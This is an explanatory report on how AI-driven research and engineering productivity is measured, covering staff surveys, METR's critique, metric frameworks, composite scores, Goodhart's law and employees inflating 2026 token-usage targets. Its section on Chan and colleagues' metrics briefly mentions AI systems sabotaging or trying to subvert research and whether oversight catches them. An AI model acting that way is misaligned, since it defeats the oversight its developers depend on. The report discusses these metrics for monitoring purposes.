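Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be "somewhat lower" than four times, but didn't say by how much. It reasoned that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and its possible biases, and it cited METR's research showing that developers can overestimate what they gain from AI. It still found a gain of several times plausible. By October the staff average was around 12 times, so the correction matters much more now than in March.

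### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises the survey of 16 people. Its objections mostly concern another of the survey's questions, about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic used the answers as its main evidence that the model could not automate the company's research.

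- **Sample size.** METR considered 16 responses too few to carry much weight, though it rated this a minor issue.
- **Granularity.** The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to tick the same box.
- **Framing.** The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model required a higher level of safeguards, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
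- **Calibration.** METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their work accurately, given its own trials, and especially what a model they have barely used could do with better tools.

Five of the 16 first gave an answer that implied higher risk. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant. One of them never answered the question directly, so Anthropic's statement that no participant thought the model met the threshold was inaccurate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from outside the survey, including its own evaluations.

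The framing would have made the model look less capable, whereas overestimating time saved makes it look more helpful. Anyone using a staff survey therefore has to consider which answer would have suited the company at the time. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and letting people enter any percentage, all of which would also improve a question about speed.

### What a fourfold gain would imply

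Ryan Greenblatt tested the March figure by working out what it would imply. On a straightforward reading, a fourfold gain is a serial speedup, worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything. Greenblatt estimated that this would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. Kwa's labour exponent of 0.55 would give about 2.1 times.

Greenblatt considered the figure very unlikely to be right. If he believed it, he would cut his median forecast for AI taking over all coding from four years to about 1.3, mainly because it would mean AI was already much more capable than he had thought. His rough guess for the gain from Mythos Preview was 1.55 times, and he thought well-informed staff at Anthropic would also choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

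Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a similarly low estimate shortly before the poll. In a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he put the total speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant the speed of overall progress, researchers would be about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, depending on whether one uses Kwa's exponent or the one implied by Greenblatt's estimate.

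Mythos Preview was a better model than those in general use when Amodei spoke, which may explain part of the gap between his figure and the poll. Bottlenecks such as compute could explain the rest, because they can limit the company to a small speedup even when each researcher honestly reports a large gain. People who have just received a new model may also be thinking of the tasks it sped up, and not yet of the slow ones that now take up most of their day.

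### Work that only AI makes worth doing

Cunningham and Whitfill use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Counting many of these tasks would overstate the total time saved, even if the estimate for each task were accurate.

Suppose a researcher wants an interactive dashboard for her data, which would take her ten hours to build by hand or one hour with AI. She would give up at most two hours of her ordinary work to have it, so she would never build it without AI. With AI, she spends one hour on something worth two hours to her, which is a gain of one hour. But if she reports in a survey how long the dashboard would have taken without AI, the calculated saving is nine hours.

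Suppose she now builds five such tools in a 40-hour week and spends the other 35 hours on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up.

| Measure | Calculation | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Time the week's work would have taken by hand | (35 + 5 × 10) / 40 | 2.13 |
| Value of the week's work | (35 + 5 × 2) / 40 | 1.13 |

Her choices show only that a dashboard is worth somewhere between one and ten hours to her. If it were worth more than ten, she would have built it by hand, and if it were worth less than one, building it would waste her time even with AI. Counting time saved values every such task at the top of that range. The five dashboards might instead be worth nine, six, four, two and one hours, which would make the week worth 1.43 times an ordinary one, far below 2.13.

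Such tasks seem to be common. Anthropic's 2025 survey found that staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped them with. One METR staff member reviewed eight of their own pull requests and counted three and a half as work of this kind. Those made up about 47% of the time METR estimated all eight would have taken by hand. If the same share applied to someone who appears to work four times as fast with AI, counting only the work she would have done anyway would reduce her speedup to about 2.1 times. The optional work would raise that figure, but probably by much less than its hours by hand suggest.

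A company can estimate how much by asking people, before they give a task to AI, whether they would otherwise do it by hand. If so, the task counts as the hours it would take by hand. If not, it counts as the hours of ordinary work they say they would give up to have it done. The researcher's dashboard would count as two hours. She has to answer before she sees the result, since a finished dashboard is easy to overvalue.

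## Choosing between one number and several

A company that has counted its code, tracked it through to release and surveyed its staff may have half a dozen estimates of the same gain, and they can differ by a factor of ten. It can publish them all or combine them into one. Most researchers who study software productivity advise against using a single number, but people who set safety thresholds need something close to a single number.

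### The five dimensions of SPACE

Margaret-Anne Storey, who proposed SPACE with Forsgren and others in 2021, says it was meant to widen a very narrow idea of productivity. Each SPACE dimension can have many metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example metric |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | How developers feel about their work, tools and team | Share of staff who report burnout |
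| Performance | The outcome of the work | How reliably the software runs |
| Activity | Counts of actions or outputs | Pull requests merged |
| Communication and collaboration | How people work together | Time a new colleague takes to settle in |
| Efficiency and flow | Progress without interruptions or delays | Number of times work changes hands |

Forsgren and her co-authors advise a team to choose metrics from at least three dimensions, including at least one based on people's reported perceptions. They also want metrics that are in tension with each other. For example, if a team counts merged pull requests and also asks developers to rate the usefulness of the reviews they receive, hasty approvals will raise the count and lower the ratings.

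In an interview with Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, Storey gave the reason for including developers' perceptions. Records can show how long code reviews take, but only developers know whether the reviews held them up or gave them good advice.

She also said the main weakness of SPACE is that companies find it broad and hard to apply. Many count pull requests instead, which she and her colleagues do not recommend. Luo and Guo (2026), in *AI-Era Software Developer Productivity and Performance Metrics*, found the same habit in a February 2026 survey of practitioners. Respondents reported widespread reliance on easily collected volume measures and had only moderate confidence in their current metrics. A large majority preferred to judge productivity by a portfolio of measures.

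SPACE organises earlier research and experience. It has no scoring method, so nobody can test it the way they can test function points, by checking whether two people get the same count. It also has no rule for what to conclude when its dimensions give conflicting results. If pull requests double, satisfaction stays flat and reliability falls by a tenth, one manager can cite SPACE to call the year a success and another can cite it to call the year a failure.

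### Google's case against a single metric

In *No Single Metric Captures Productivity* (2019), Ciera Jaspan and Caitlin Sadowski, both then at Google, go further than most critics of single metrics. They think that even looking for one adequate metric does harm, and they advise choosing a set of metrics to answer a specific question. For example, a team that wants to know whether a new testing tool saves time needs different metrics from one that wants to know why its engineers are leaving.

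Google's researchers measure speed, ease and quality together because improving one can worsen another. In Engineering Enablement's *How Google Measures Developer Productivity*, Jaspan gives the example that a company could speed up by abolishing code review, and a speed metric would record only the gain. Jaspan and Green (2024) compare a productivity measure to a scientific model, which always leaves something out, so the question is whether the omission matters.

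A thought experiment in one of the abstracts on Google Research's *Ciera Jaspan* page shows how a metric can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. If a class of technical debt vanished overnight, such as old settings that engineers have to find and delete, productivity would surely rise. But engineers would stop submitting changes to remove those settings, so their count of changes could fall.

Some evidence from Google also suggests that perceptions are worth collecting. Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022), in *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?*, followed the same developers over time. When developers thought their code had improved, they tended to report higher productivity later, but higher reported productivity did not tend to be followed by better-rated code. This order suggests that code quality affects productivity. Both measures were developers' opinions, so the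 study cannot show how closely either matched the work.

Another study compared developers' opinions with records of their work, using more than 1,200 Google projects and 7,200 survey responses. Developers who devoted more of their time and code to new features also felt less hindered by technical debt. So opinions and records agree in some respects, but this does not mean that developers can judge how many times faster AI has made them.

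### Developer experience and the DX Core 4

Because SPACE was difficult to apply, Storey and Forsgren published a narrower framework for developer experience in 2023 with Abi Noda and Michaela Greiler. It focuses on how developers are held back by slow feedback from tools and colleagues, the mental effort a task demands, and interruptions to concentration. They recommend starting with surveys. Forsgren told Orosz that companies usually need one to three years to clean and check their system data, and that when surveys and system data disagree, she has more often found the surveys to be right.

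All four had an interest in this advice. Noda runs DX, which sells developer surveys and measurement tools, and the other three worked for or advised it. Orosz, who disclosed these ties, is an investor in DX.

DX later combined DORA, SPACE and developer experience into the DX Core 4, which has four dimensions: speed, effectiveness, quality and business impact. Its main measures include:

- merged pull requests per engineer, for speed
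- a Developer Experience Index built from survey answers, for effectiveness
- the change failure rate, for quality
- the share of time that developers spend on new work, for business impact.

The framework is easier to apply than SPACE because DX has already chosen the metrics. But its speed measure is the pull request count that Storey warned about. *Revisiting the DX Core 4 in the age of AI* (2026), published in DX's newsletter Engineering Enablement, defends the count as a measure of how well work flows through a whole organisation and rejects its use to judge individuals. However, a company-wide count can also rise because checks have become weaker, as they did at He and colleagues' company.

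In DX's data, the gain in pull requests from AI tools is about 7.8%, far below most published claims. DX is a vendor, but because it sells tools for measuring AI's benefits, it has little obvious reason to understate the gain.

DX's argument for surveys is weaker. Engineering Enablement's *Measuring the impact of AI coding tools* argues that the bias in people's estimates stays about the same over time, so it largely cancels out when a company compares two surveys. The trials of AI tools give reason to doubt this, since Peng's programmers underestimated their gain and METR's developers overestimated theirs. If staff overstate their output by a factor of 1.2 in one survey and 1.5 in the next, the company will report 25% growth even if output hasn't changed.

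Microsoft's EngThrive framework, which resembles Google's, measures outcomes by speed, ease and quality, and uses activity counts only as clues to why those outcomes changed. Under that rule, an eightfold rise in merged code would need an explanation and would not itself count as the productivity gain.

### Fourteen metrics for automated research

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI developers. They proposed 14 metrics in four groups.

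| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI's scores on research tasks; people, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in compute needed for a given performance |
| Survey | Staff views of AI's use and benefits; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work, by level of oversight; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research |
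| Organisational | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how compute is divided between uses; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |

Chan and colleagues share the central idea of SPACE, that the strengths of one metric can offset the weaknesses of another. For example, compute's share of a company's spending could rise because AI is replacing labour or because the company has started a larger training run. Data on how the company divides its compute among uses would help to distinguish these explanations, since replacing labour should increase the compute used by its own coding and research agents.

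The dimensions of SPACE are all aspects of productivity, and a team would like to improve on each of them. Chan and colleagues instead track three separate things: how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing, and whether human oversight is keeping up. More automation is neither good nor bad in itself, so an average of their 14 metrics would have no clear meaning. The warning signs come from combinations, such as AI taking a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increase.

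They also expect companies to be reluctant to publish the metrics, which matters less to a team measuring itself. They rate each metric by how hard it is to collect and how sensitive it is to publish, and they warn that a developer might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. The metrics could mislead even when everyone is honest. If AI does every task except setting the research direction, nearly all 14 metrics could show heavy automation while progress stays slow. Automating that last task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

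Two of the 14 measures, scores on research tasks and tests for misaligned behaviour, were already common in system cards when the paper appeared. The public has since learned more about staff estimates from Anthropic's March poll and METR's October assessment, but neither breaks the estimates down by team or type of task, so they don't show whether safety research is keeping pace. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models made a small comparison between people and AI, with two researchers on the human side.

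Only partial figures are available for compute. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor summarising figures from OpenAI, the company's median researcher used $14 of inference (running trained models) a day in late March and more than $600 by mid-August. In its listing documents, Anthropic compares the value of its internal Claude use with its spending on staff. Neither figure shows what share of all compute goes to internal agents or what share of the research budget goes to compute. Developers have described individual incidents of AI misbehaviour, but a rate cannot be calculated from these descriptions. No developer seems to publish regular figures for researchers' time, AI's part in major decisions, or what AI may do without approval.

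### Why people still want one figure

A safety threshold is either met or not. Anthropic's is met if AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, which Chan and colleagues quote, is met if a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Someone has to decide how to combine a set of 14 readings to tell whether either threshold has been met.

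The public also needs a trend it can follow. Readers can understand that a figure went from 2 to 4 in a year, but few will follow five metrics that moved in different directions and whose definitions changed.

The strongest argument for a single number is that a long list lets a company choose the flattering item. With results like those of Demirer and colleagues, it could quote lines of code and leave out releases. A long list is also more likely to contain a gain that is due to chance. If each of 14 independent metrics has a 5% chance of showing an impressive gain when nothing has changed, there is a 51% chance that at least one will. A single number prevents the company from choosing among metrics, provided it fixes the definition before it sees the results.

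Companies also have a commercial reason to use a single number. Cognition chose human-equivalent hours partly because it can multiply them by engineers' salaries and report a sum of money.

### Developer Horsepower

A 2026 proposal called Developer Horsepower uses a single number, useful work per day. It calculates this by multiplying the number of AI-assisted pull requests by the human effort each would have needed, which it sets at eight hours.

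Suppose a team merges 20 such requests in a week. The formula credits AI with 160 hours, a week's work for four full-time engineers. If 15 of the requests were half-hour fixes and the other five would have taken 16 hours each, the true total is 87.5 hours.

Engineering Enablement criticises the flat eight hours for this reason, but its main objection applies to any version of the formula. Managers want to know whether the organisation can deliver more, and hours replaced do not measure that. DX found that developers spend only about 14% of their week writing code. AI removes some of their other work, shifts some and adds new tasks such as checking AI's output, so the total time saved is not simply the sum of the hours saved on each request.

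DX would instead track the gain from pull requests through to deployments, check whether developers spend the time they save on new work, and use failure rates and satisfaction as guardrails. If throughput and failures both rise, DX concludes that the company has only moved the burden somewhere less visible. This is one of the few explicit rules in the literature for handling conflicting metrics.

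DX's objection to human-equivalent hours is hard to reconcile with its own list of recommended AI metrics, which includes "human-equivalent hours" of work by autonomous agents. The unit is useful because the estimate for each task can vary with the task's size. Epoch AI had AI models estimate the human effort behind every merged pull request in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days included work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats such estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved.

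A figure in units of working time can measure activity rather than output. One example is the figure Tunguz reports for OpenAI's research staff, who logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August.

### A worked composite

Suppose a company wants one multiplier to summarize how its work has changed since it adopted AI. It merges eight times as much code, releases 1.3 times as often, and is 0.9 times as reliable. The first two figures match Anthropic's code count and the GitHub study's release figure, and the third is invented.

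The simplest choice is the average, $(8 + 1.3 + 0.9)/3 = 3.4$. Another is the geometric mean, which multiplies the three and takes the cube root:

$$(8 \times 1.3 \times 0.9)^{1/3} \approx 2.1$$

The company might instead decide that releases matter most and code least, and give code a weight of 0.1, releases 0.6 and reliability 0.3:

$$8^{0.1} \times 1.3^{0.6} \times 0.9^{0.3} \approx 1.4$$

If a safety threshold were a composite of 2, the company would have crossed it under two of the three methods, even though all three use the same data.

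The average is the hardest to defend because it depends on which period is the baseline. If the company sets the present to 1, its old levels were 0.125, 0.77 and 1.11, which average 0.67. That makes the present 1.5 times the past rather than 3.4 times. The geometric mean gives 2.1 with either baseline.

The methods also respond very differently to the amount of code, the least reliable input. The table shows what happens if it rises to 45 times its old level, as Anthropic's may have done in the third quarter of 2026, and nothing else changes.

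| Method | Code at 8 times | Code at 45 times |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| Equal-weight geometric mean | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Geometric mean, weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Users would have seen no improvement between the two columns, yet the average more than quadruples.

A composite score also lets a gain in one measure hide a loss in another. With equal weights in the geometric mean, the company could halve its reliability and restore the score by merging twice as much code. With the third set of weights, it would have to merge eight times as much. Choosing weights therefore means deciding how much extra code makes up for a given loss of reliability, and few companies would want to state that openly.

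Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift is also a composite, but it weights the parts of the job by their share of working time, which a company could check in its records. Code, releases and reliability are not separate parts of a job. Extra code contributes to releases, so the release figure already includes its effect, and averaging the two counts it twice. If reliability means the share of releases that work, it is better to multiply the release and reliability figures, which gives $1.3 \times 0.9$, or about 1.2 times as many working releases.

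A headline multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without its components and weights. A company that wanted to announce a threefold gain could give code a weight of about 0.51 and divide the rest equally between releases and reliability. Readers who saw only the threefold figure could not tell that the company had chosen the weights to produce it.

### One headline figure, a range or a trigger

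One compromise is to require the company to always publish certain other figures with its headline figure. In the example, the headline could be releases at 1.3, with reliability at 0.9 and code at 8 beside it. The company could also adopt DX's guardrail as a rule and claim no gain in any period when reliability falls by more than 5%, which would rule out a claim in this example. This approach suits public reporting, but journalists and investors may still repeat the headline alone, so it should be the figure that is least misleading on its own.

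A range shows uncertainty better than a single number. The company could report a gain of between 1.4 and 3.4, depending on the method. But that range includes 2, so it doesn't settle whether the gain has passed a threshold of 2 unless the company has said beforehand which end counts. A cautious rule would use the top of the range, but that would give the company an incentive to leave out methods that give high results. An outside body should therefore help choose the methods. The range also reflects only differences between methods, and errors in the three inputs would widen it.

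The third option is to set a trigger level for each metric and start a review whenever any one of them crosses its level. High scores on other metrics cannot cancel a warning, and nobody has to agree on weights. This approach suits Chan and colleagues' metrics better than an average does, because a rise in attempts to subvert research deserves attention regardless of changes in headcount.

However, if the 14 metrics were independent and each had a 5% false alarm rate, this rule would start an unnecessary review in about half of all quarterly checks. Requiring two metrics to cross their triggers would reduce that to about 15%, and setting each trigger to a 1% false alarm rate would reduce it to about 13%. Either change would make it easier to miss a real acceleration that first appears in a single metric. Since metrics from one company tend to move together, the real false alarm rate would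 probably be lower than these figures.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the trigger starts. If it only requires staff and outside evaluators to spend a week examining the evidence, a few wasted reviews a year do little harm compared with missing a doubling in the pace of research. If it stops a training run automatically, the developer will want far fewer false alarms and press for higher trigger levels. A developer could reasonably let any single metric start a review, and make disruptive precautions depend on the review's estimate of the overall research speedup.

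## The 2023 McKinsey dispute and what targets do to measures

When a company publishes a productivity figure or bases a decision on it, its staff have a reason to make the figure go up or down. Software engineers argued about this most publicly in August 2023, after the management consultancy McKinsey published an article for executives called *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*.

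### What McKinsey proposed

McKinsey argued that companies measure sales and customer service well but hardly measure software development. It kept the DORA and SPACE measures and added four "opportunity-focused" ones, which a company can collect from surveys or from records it already has:

- the share of developers' time spent in the "inner loop" of coding, building and testing their own code, as opposed to the "outer loop" of integrating, releasing and deploying it
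- the Developer Velocity Index, a survey that compares a company's tools and working practices with those of its peers
- contribution analysis, which estimates how much each person adds to the team's list of planned work
- a talent capability score, which summarises the skills of the company's developers.

According to McKinsey, top technology companies aim for developers to spend up to 70% of their time in the inner loop. McKinsey's contribution analysis takes data from a task tracker such as Jira and adjusts it with a proprietary algorithm. One company learned that its most talented developers were spending a lot of time on design sessions and coordination between teams, and changed their roles so they could code more.

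Nearly 20 companies had used the approach. McKinsey reported 20–30% fewer customer-reported defects, a 20% improvement in employee experience scores and a 60-point improvement in customer satisfaction ratings. None of these results measures productivity, because none relates output to working time. McKinsey also gave no comparison group. Companies often hire consultants after a bad year, and many would have improved without them.

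### Effort, output, outcome and impact

Two weeks later, Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, and Gergely Orosz replied in *Measuring developer productivity?*. They divide software work into four steps: effort (their word for activity), output, outcome and impact. Outcome means a change in how customers behave, such as getting stuck less often while signing up, and impact is what the company gets back, such as revenue.

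Beck and Orosz argue that the earlier in this chain a company measures, the easier measuring is and the more likely it is to change people's behaviour in unwanted ways. A developer can double her merged changes by splitting each one in two, without affecting anything later in the chain. She can't double the company's revenue on her own, but for the same reason, a company that measures only profit can't tell how much of it came from her. Beck and Orosz found that nearly all the metrics McKinsey added measure effort or output.

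They explain the contrast with other departments in the same way. Beck recalls a meeting where a sales manager reported $520,000 of sales against a target of $600,000 and could say which salespeople had fallen short. Companies judge recruiters by the number of posts they fill. Sales and posts filled both come late in the chain from effort to results, and nobody judges salespeople by how many emails they send.

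Late measures can also distort behaviour. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo after staff with sales targets opened up to two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. Beck and Orosz argue that late measures are less likely than earlier ones to cause distortion, but they accept that measuring only outcomes and impact has dangers.

Beck's example from Facebook, where he worked for seven years, shows how a harmless measure can become a target. The company surveyed developers about how they felt about their work, and for a year the answers were useful. Then it combined them into one score to track the trend. Later the scores appeared in managers' performance reviews, and each director's score became the average of the scores below them in the organization. Directors pressed managers for better scores, and some managers offered developers a good review in return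 for a score of 5.

After Uber introduced a dashboard, some managers set monthly targets for the number of code changes. Engineers began submitting far more, smaller changes, which greatly increased the load on the automated systems that test each change, but the amount of code barely changed. An analyst who counted only changes would have reported a gain in productivity.

### Dan North's review

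The software consultant Daniel Terhorst-North (also known as Dan North) went through McKinsey's article claim by claim in his *McKinsey Developer Productivity Review* (2023). His main objection is that McKinsey treats typing code as the work and everything else as waste. Most programming, in his experience, is learning about the customer's business, understanding the problem and choosing among solutions. So even if AI tools doubled the speed of writing code, he doubted they would make developers twice as fast, as McKinsey had suggested they might for some tasks.

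Terhorst-North thinks the best developers are often most valuable when they help others, so he would not have moved the talented developers in McKinsey's example out of design sessions. He also disputes McKinsey's classification of managing test data as low-value work. He had worked at an internet provider that mistakenly told 16,000 customers it was cutting off their broadband, because a test run had used real addresses.

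He compares measuring one developer's contribution to measuring that of one piston in an engine. This overstates his case, because companies have to decide whom to promote, and he himself suggests assessing people by asking their colleagues whom they most want on the team and why. Those answers could become unreliable, as Facebook's survey did, if they began to determine pay.

### The executives' case

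Executives have good reasons to want a productivity figure. Engineering often costs more than sales, and at the meeting Beck describes, the engineering managers could report only which features were finished and which were late. Beck and Orosz warn that if engineering leaders refuse to measure anything, the chief executive may bring in McKinsey. Executives will also make cuts with or without a good measure, and in a hurry they may count pull requests to decide whom to dismiss.

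The critics offered few numbers of their own. Besides DORA and SPACE, Beck and Orosz suggest that each team should release at least one thing a week that customers can use, and deliver the business impact it has promised. The weekly release is an output, and neither suggestion can show whether a team has become 1.2 or three times as productive. Terhorst-North's preferred measures, a team's lead time and throughput tracked over several months, would come closer to measuring that.

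Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides value DORA and SPACE and consider lines of code and commits poor measures. McKinsey itself warned that developers will submit smaller changes if a company counts commits, and that deployment frequency can't show how well an individual is doing. Both sides also think engineering can be measured. Terhorst-North first accused McKinsey of calling it too complex to measure, then corrected himself. They disagree mainly about whether a company can score individuals on their completed tasks without distorting their work. McKinsey's algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders couldn't test whether it avoided this distortion.

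### Why targets distort measures

Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. Economists had found stable relationships between the amount of money in an economy and other quantities, such as interest rates. These relationships broke down when governments tried to control the economy through them, because banks and borrowers changed their behaviour. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased the law in its popular form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

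The number of merged changes follows the same pattern. It may track useful work fairly well while nobody cares about it, because engineers merge a change when they have finished something. Once the number matters, engineers have other reasons to merge.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that a target can do harm even if nobody cheats. When two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one, a stronger reward for that task draws effort away from the other. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which can lead teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out. The best reward for the measurable task may be weak, or even zero if people would do a reasonable amount of both tasks for a fixed salary.

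Suppose an engineer spends $c$ hours a week writing changes and $k$ hours checking her colleagues' changes. The company needs both, and the value of her week is $2\sqrt{ck}$. It can count her merged changes, but it can't tell a careful check from a quick glance. It therefore pays her a bonus of $b$ for each hour of writing, which it infers from the number of changes. She cares about the value of her work as well as the bonus, finds longer hours increasingly tiring, and won't work more than 40. She chooses $c$ and $k$ to maximise

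$$2\sqrt{ck} + b\,c - \frac{(c+k)^2}{64}, \qquad c+k \le 40$$

At the best split, an extra hour of writing is worth as much to her as an extra hour of checking. If $x = \sqrt{c/k}$, this means that

$$\frac{1}{x} + b = x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{b + \sqrt{b^2+4}}{2}$$

She works $32x$ hours until she reaches her limit of 40. The table assumes that each change takes her two hours to write.

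| Bonus $b$ | Hours writing | Hours checking | Changes merged | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 |
| 0.25 | 20.4 | 15.9 | 10.2 | 36.0 |
| 0.45 | 24.4 | 15.6 | 12.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 | 28.9 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 34.1 | 5.9 | 17.1 | 28.3 |

A small bonus helps because she puts in more hours. At a bonus of 0.45 she reaches her limit on hours, and any further writing time comes out of checking. With a bonus of 2, she merges 2.1 times as many changes as with no bonus, but her week is worth 12% less. If she had already been working 40 hours without a bonus, her week would have been worth 40 and any bonus would have lowered it.

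Every change in this example took two hours of work. If she also split her changes, as engineers did at Uber, the count would rise further with no extra work.

Robert Austin described the same rise and fall in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (1996). In his model, a manager can measure only some of what the customer needs. As the manager puts more pressure on the measured part, the indicator and true performance both rise at first. Then true performance falls while the indicator keeps rising, which Austin calls dysfunction. The manager sees only the indicator and may conclude that the pressure is working.

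Austin also distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant only to inform. Informational measurement should not distort behaviour, but only if staff believe nobody will use it to judge them, and managers find it hard to make that promise convincing.

### Targets for AI use in 2026

In early 2026 several large companies began to encourage or require staff to use AI, and many measured that use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Tokens are closer to an input than an output, so they come at the start of Beck and Orosz's chain.

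A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked the token use of more than 85,000 staff and gave the top 250 titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some staff left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Orosz, in *The Pulse*, estimates that these tokens would have cost about $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, though Meta probably paid far less. Engineers told him that the people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and one blamed careless AI-written code for some of Meta's outages.

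Some engineers inflated their AI use without competing for first place. One at Microsoft told Orosz that he did it only to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI". He asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered and had it build prototypes he never meant to use. Salesforce showed engineers a minimum expected spend, at one point $170 a month across two tools, and let them look up colleagues' spending. Many worked out the average and spent slightly more.

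Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. In May, the Financial Times article *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* described employees giving agents pointless work. Amazon had told staff that token figures would not count in performance evaluations, but several believed that managers were watching them anyway, which is the problem Austin described. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

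Companies responded in different ways:

- **Meta** lost its leaderboard two days after the first press report. Orosz writes that the company removed it, whereas Meta told Munis that the employee did so without being asked. In September, Meta told staff that reviews would no longer consider AI use, according to Exame's *Metas de uso de IA chegam às equipes* (2026).
- **Amazon** closed its Kirorank leaderboard in May. Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that a senior vice president blamed the cost of inflated use, and that Amazon switched to "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code.
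- **Shopify**, which had a token leaderboard in 2025, renamed it a usage dashboard, cut off access when someone's spending suddenly jumped, and had its head of engineering ask the biggest spenders what they were building.

Shopify's approach is the most interesting of these because the company kept the measure and weakened the incentive. In March, The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use* (2026) quoted Orosz defending leaderboards as a very cheap way to learn how people work with AI. By April he was likening token counts to lines of code. Shopify's experience suggests that both views can be right, since managers used high counts to decide whom to talk to but still had to find out whether the work was any good.

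Rising bills also led companies to cap staff use of AI. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reports that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart had begun to do so by June. A cap is also a target, and staff near it may skip useful checks to save tokens.

Amazon went further on 27 October, when it published guidelines for its engineers that describe token use, adoption rates, code changes and code reviews as "deeply flawed" measures when disconnected from results. The guidelines also say that engineers who find that AI doesn't help with a task should regard this as "a finding, not a failing" (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*). Amazon instead looks at product launches and successful changes in production, according to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*. These come later in the chain, but teams could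 still inflate the number of launches by splitting one into three.

Some employers have retreated from usage targets, but KPMG's American consulting division set one of 75% for many of its roughly 10,000 staff, who can compare their figures with their colleagues'.

### A measured test of a usage target

Press reports show that people inflated their AI use but not how common this was. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured it at a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The target significantly increased first-time use, but many employees stopped at almost exactly 200 queries, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

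The company then revised the incentives and lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, so the researchers could compare branches that had changed with those that had not. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. If 31 of every 100 queries were repeated or off-task just before the change, about four of those remained afterward, while useful queries fell from 69 to about 66. The researchers could not distinguish the fall in useful queries from zero.

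Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. This is a large effect for dropping some pointless queries, and the lower target may not explain all of it, since the company also changed the incentives. Still, the result resembles the lower half of the worked example, where the company gains by weakening the reward.

### What this means for acceleration figures

Anthropic says it does not reward engineers for the number of lines they write, which makes its line counts less open to distortion than if it did. But pay isn't the only incentive. Meta's leaderboard offered only titles, and the Microsoft engineer was worried about his job. A company that wants to rely on a measure should therefore ask who can see each person's figure, as well as whether it affects pay.

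Targets can most easily distort figures based on AI use, such as the roughly fortyfold rise in daily inference by OpenAI's median researcher between March and August. In March, OpenAI had a staff leaderboard for token use, and the heaviest user on it went through 210 billion tokens in a week. A few extreme users have little effect on a median, but at Salesforce and Microsoft, people in the middle used more than they needed so as not to stand out. Most of the rise probably reflects better agents and more work given to them, but it can't be read as a fortyfold rise in useful research.

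Staff estimates of their own productivity can be distorted too. In a survey of 1,000 American workers by Visier, which sells workforce analytics software, 48% admitted to exaggerating their use or knowledge of AI to colleagues or managers. An anonymous poll that reports only company-wide results gives people less reason to exaggerate than one that lets managers compare teams. Facebook's survey suggests that a company running such a poll would have to keep resisting the temptation to break the results down.

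Comparing a figure with an earlier baseline causes a less obvious problem. In 2024 few engineers had any reason to care how much of their code came from AI or how many tokens they used. By 2026 these figures appeared in press reports and sometimes in performance reviews. Even if a company defines the measure identically in both years, the later figure includes whatever people did to raise it, so the ratio of the later figure to the earlier one is too high. An analyst can look for signs of this, such as a cluster of people just above a target, or a count that no longer rises and falls with finished projects.

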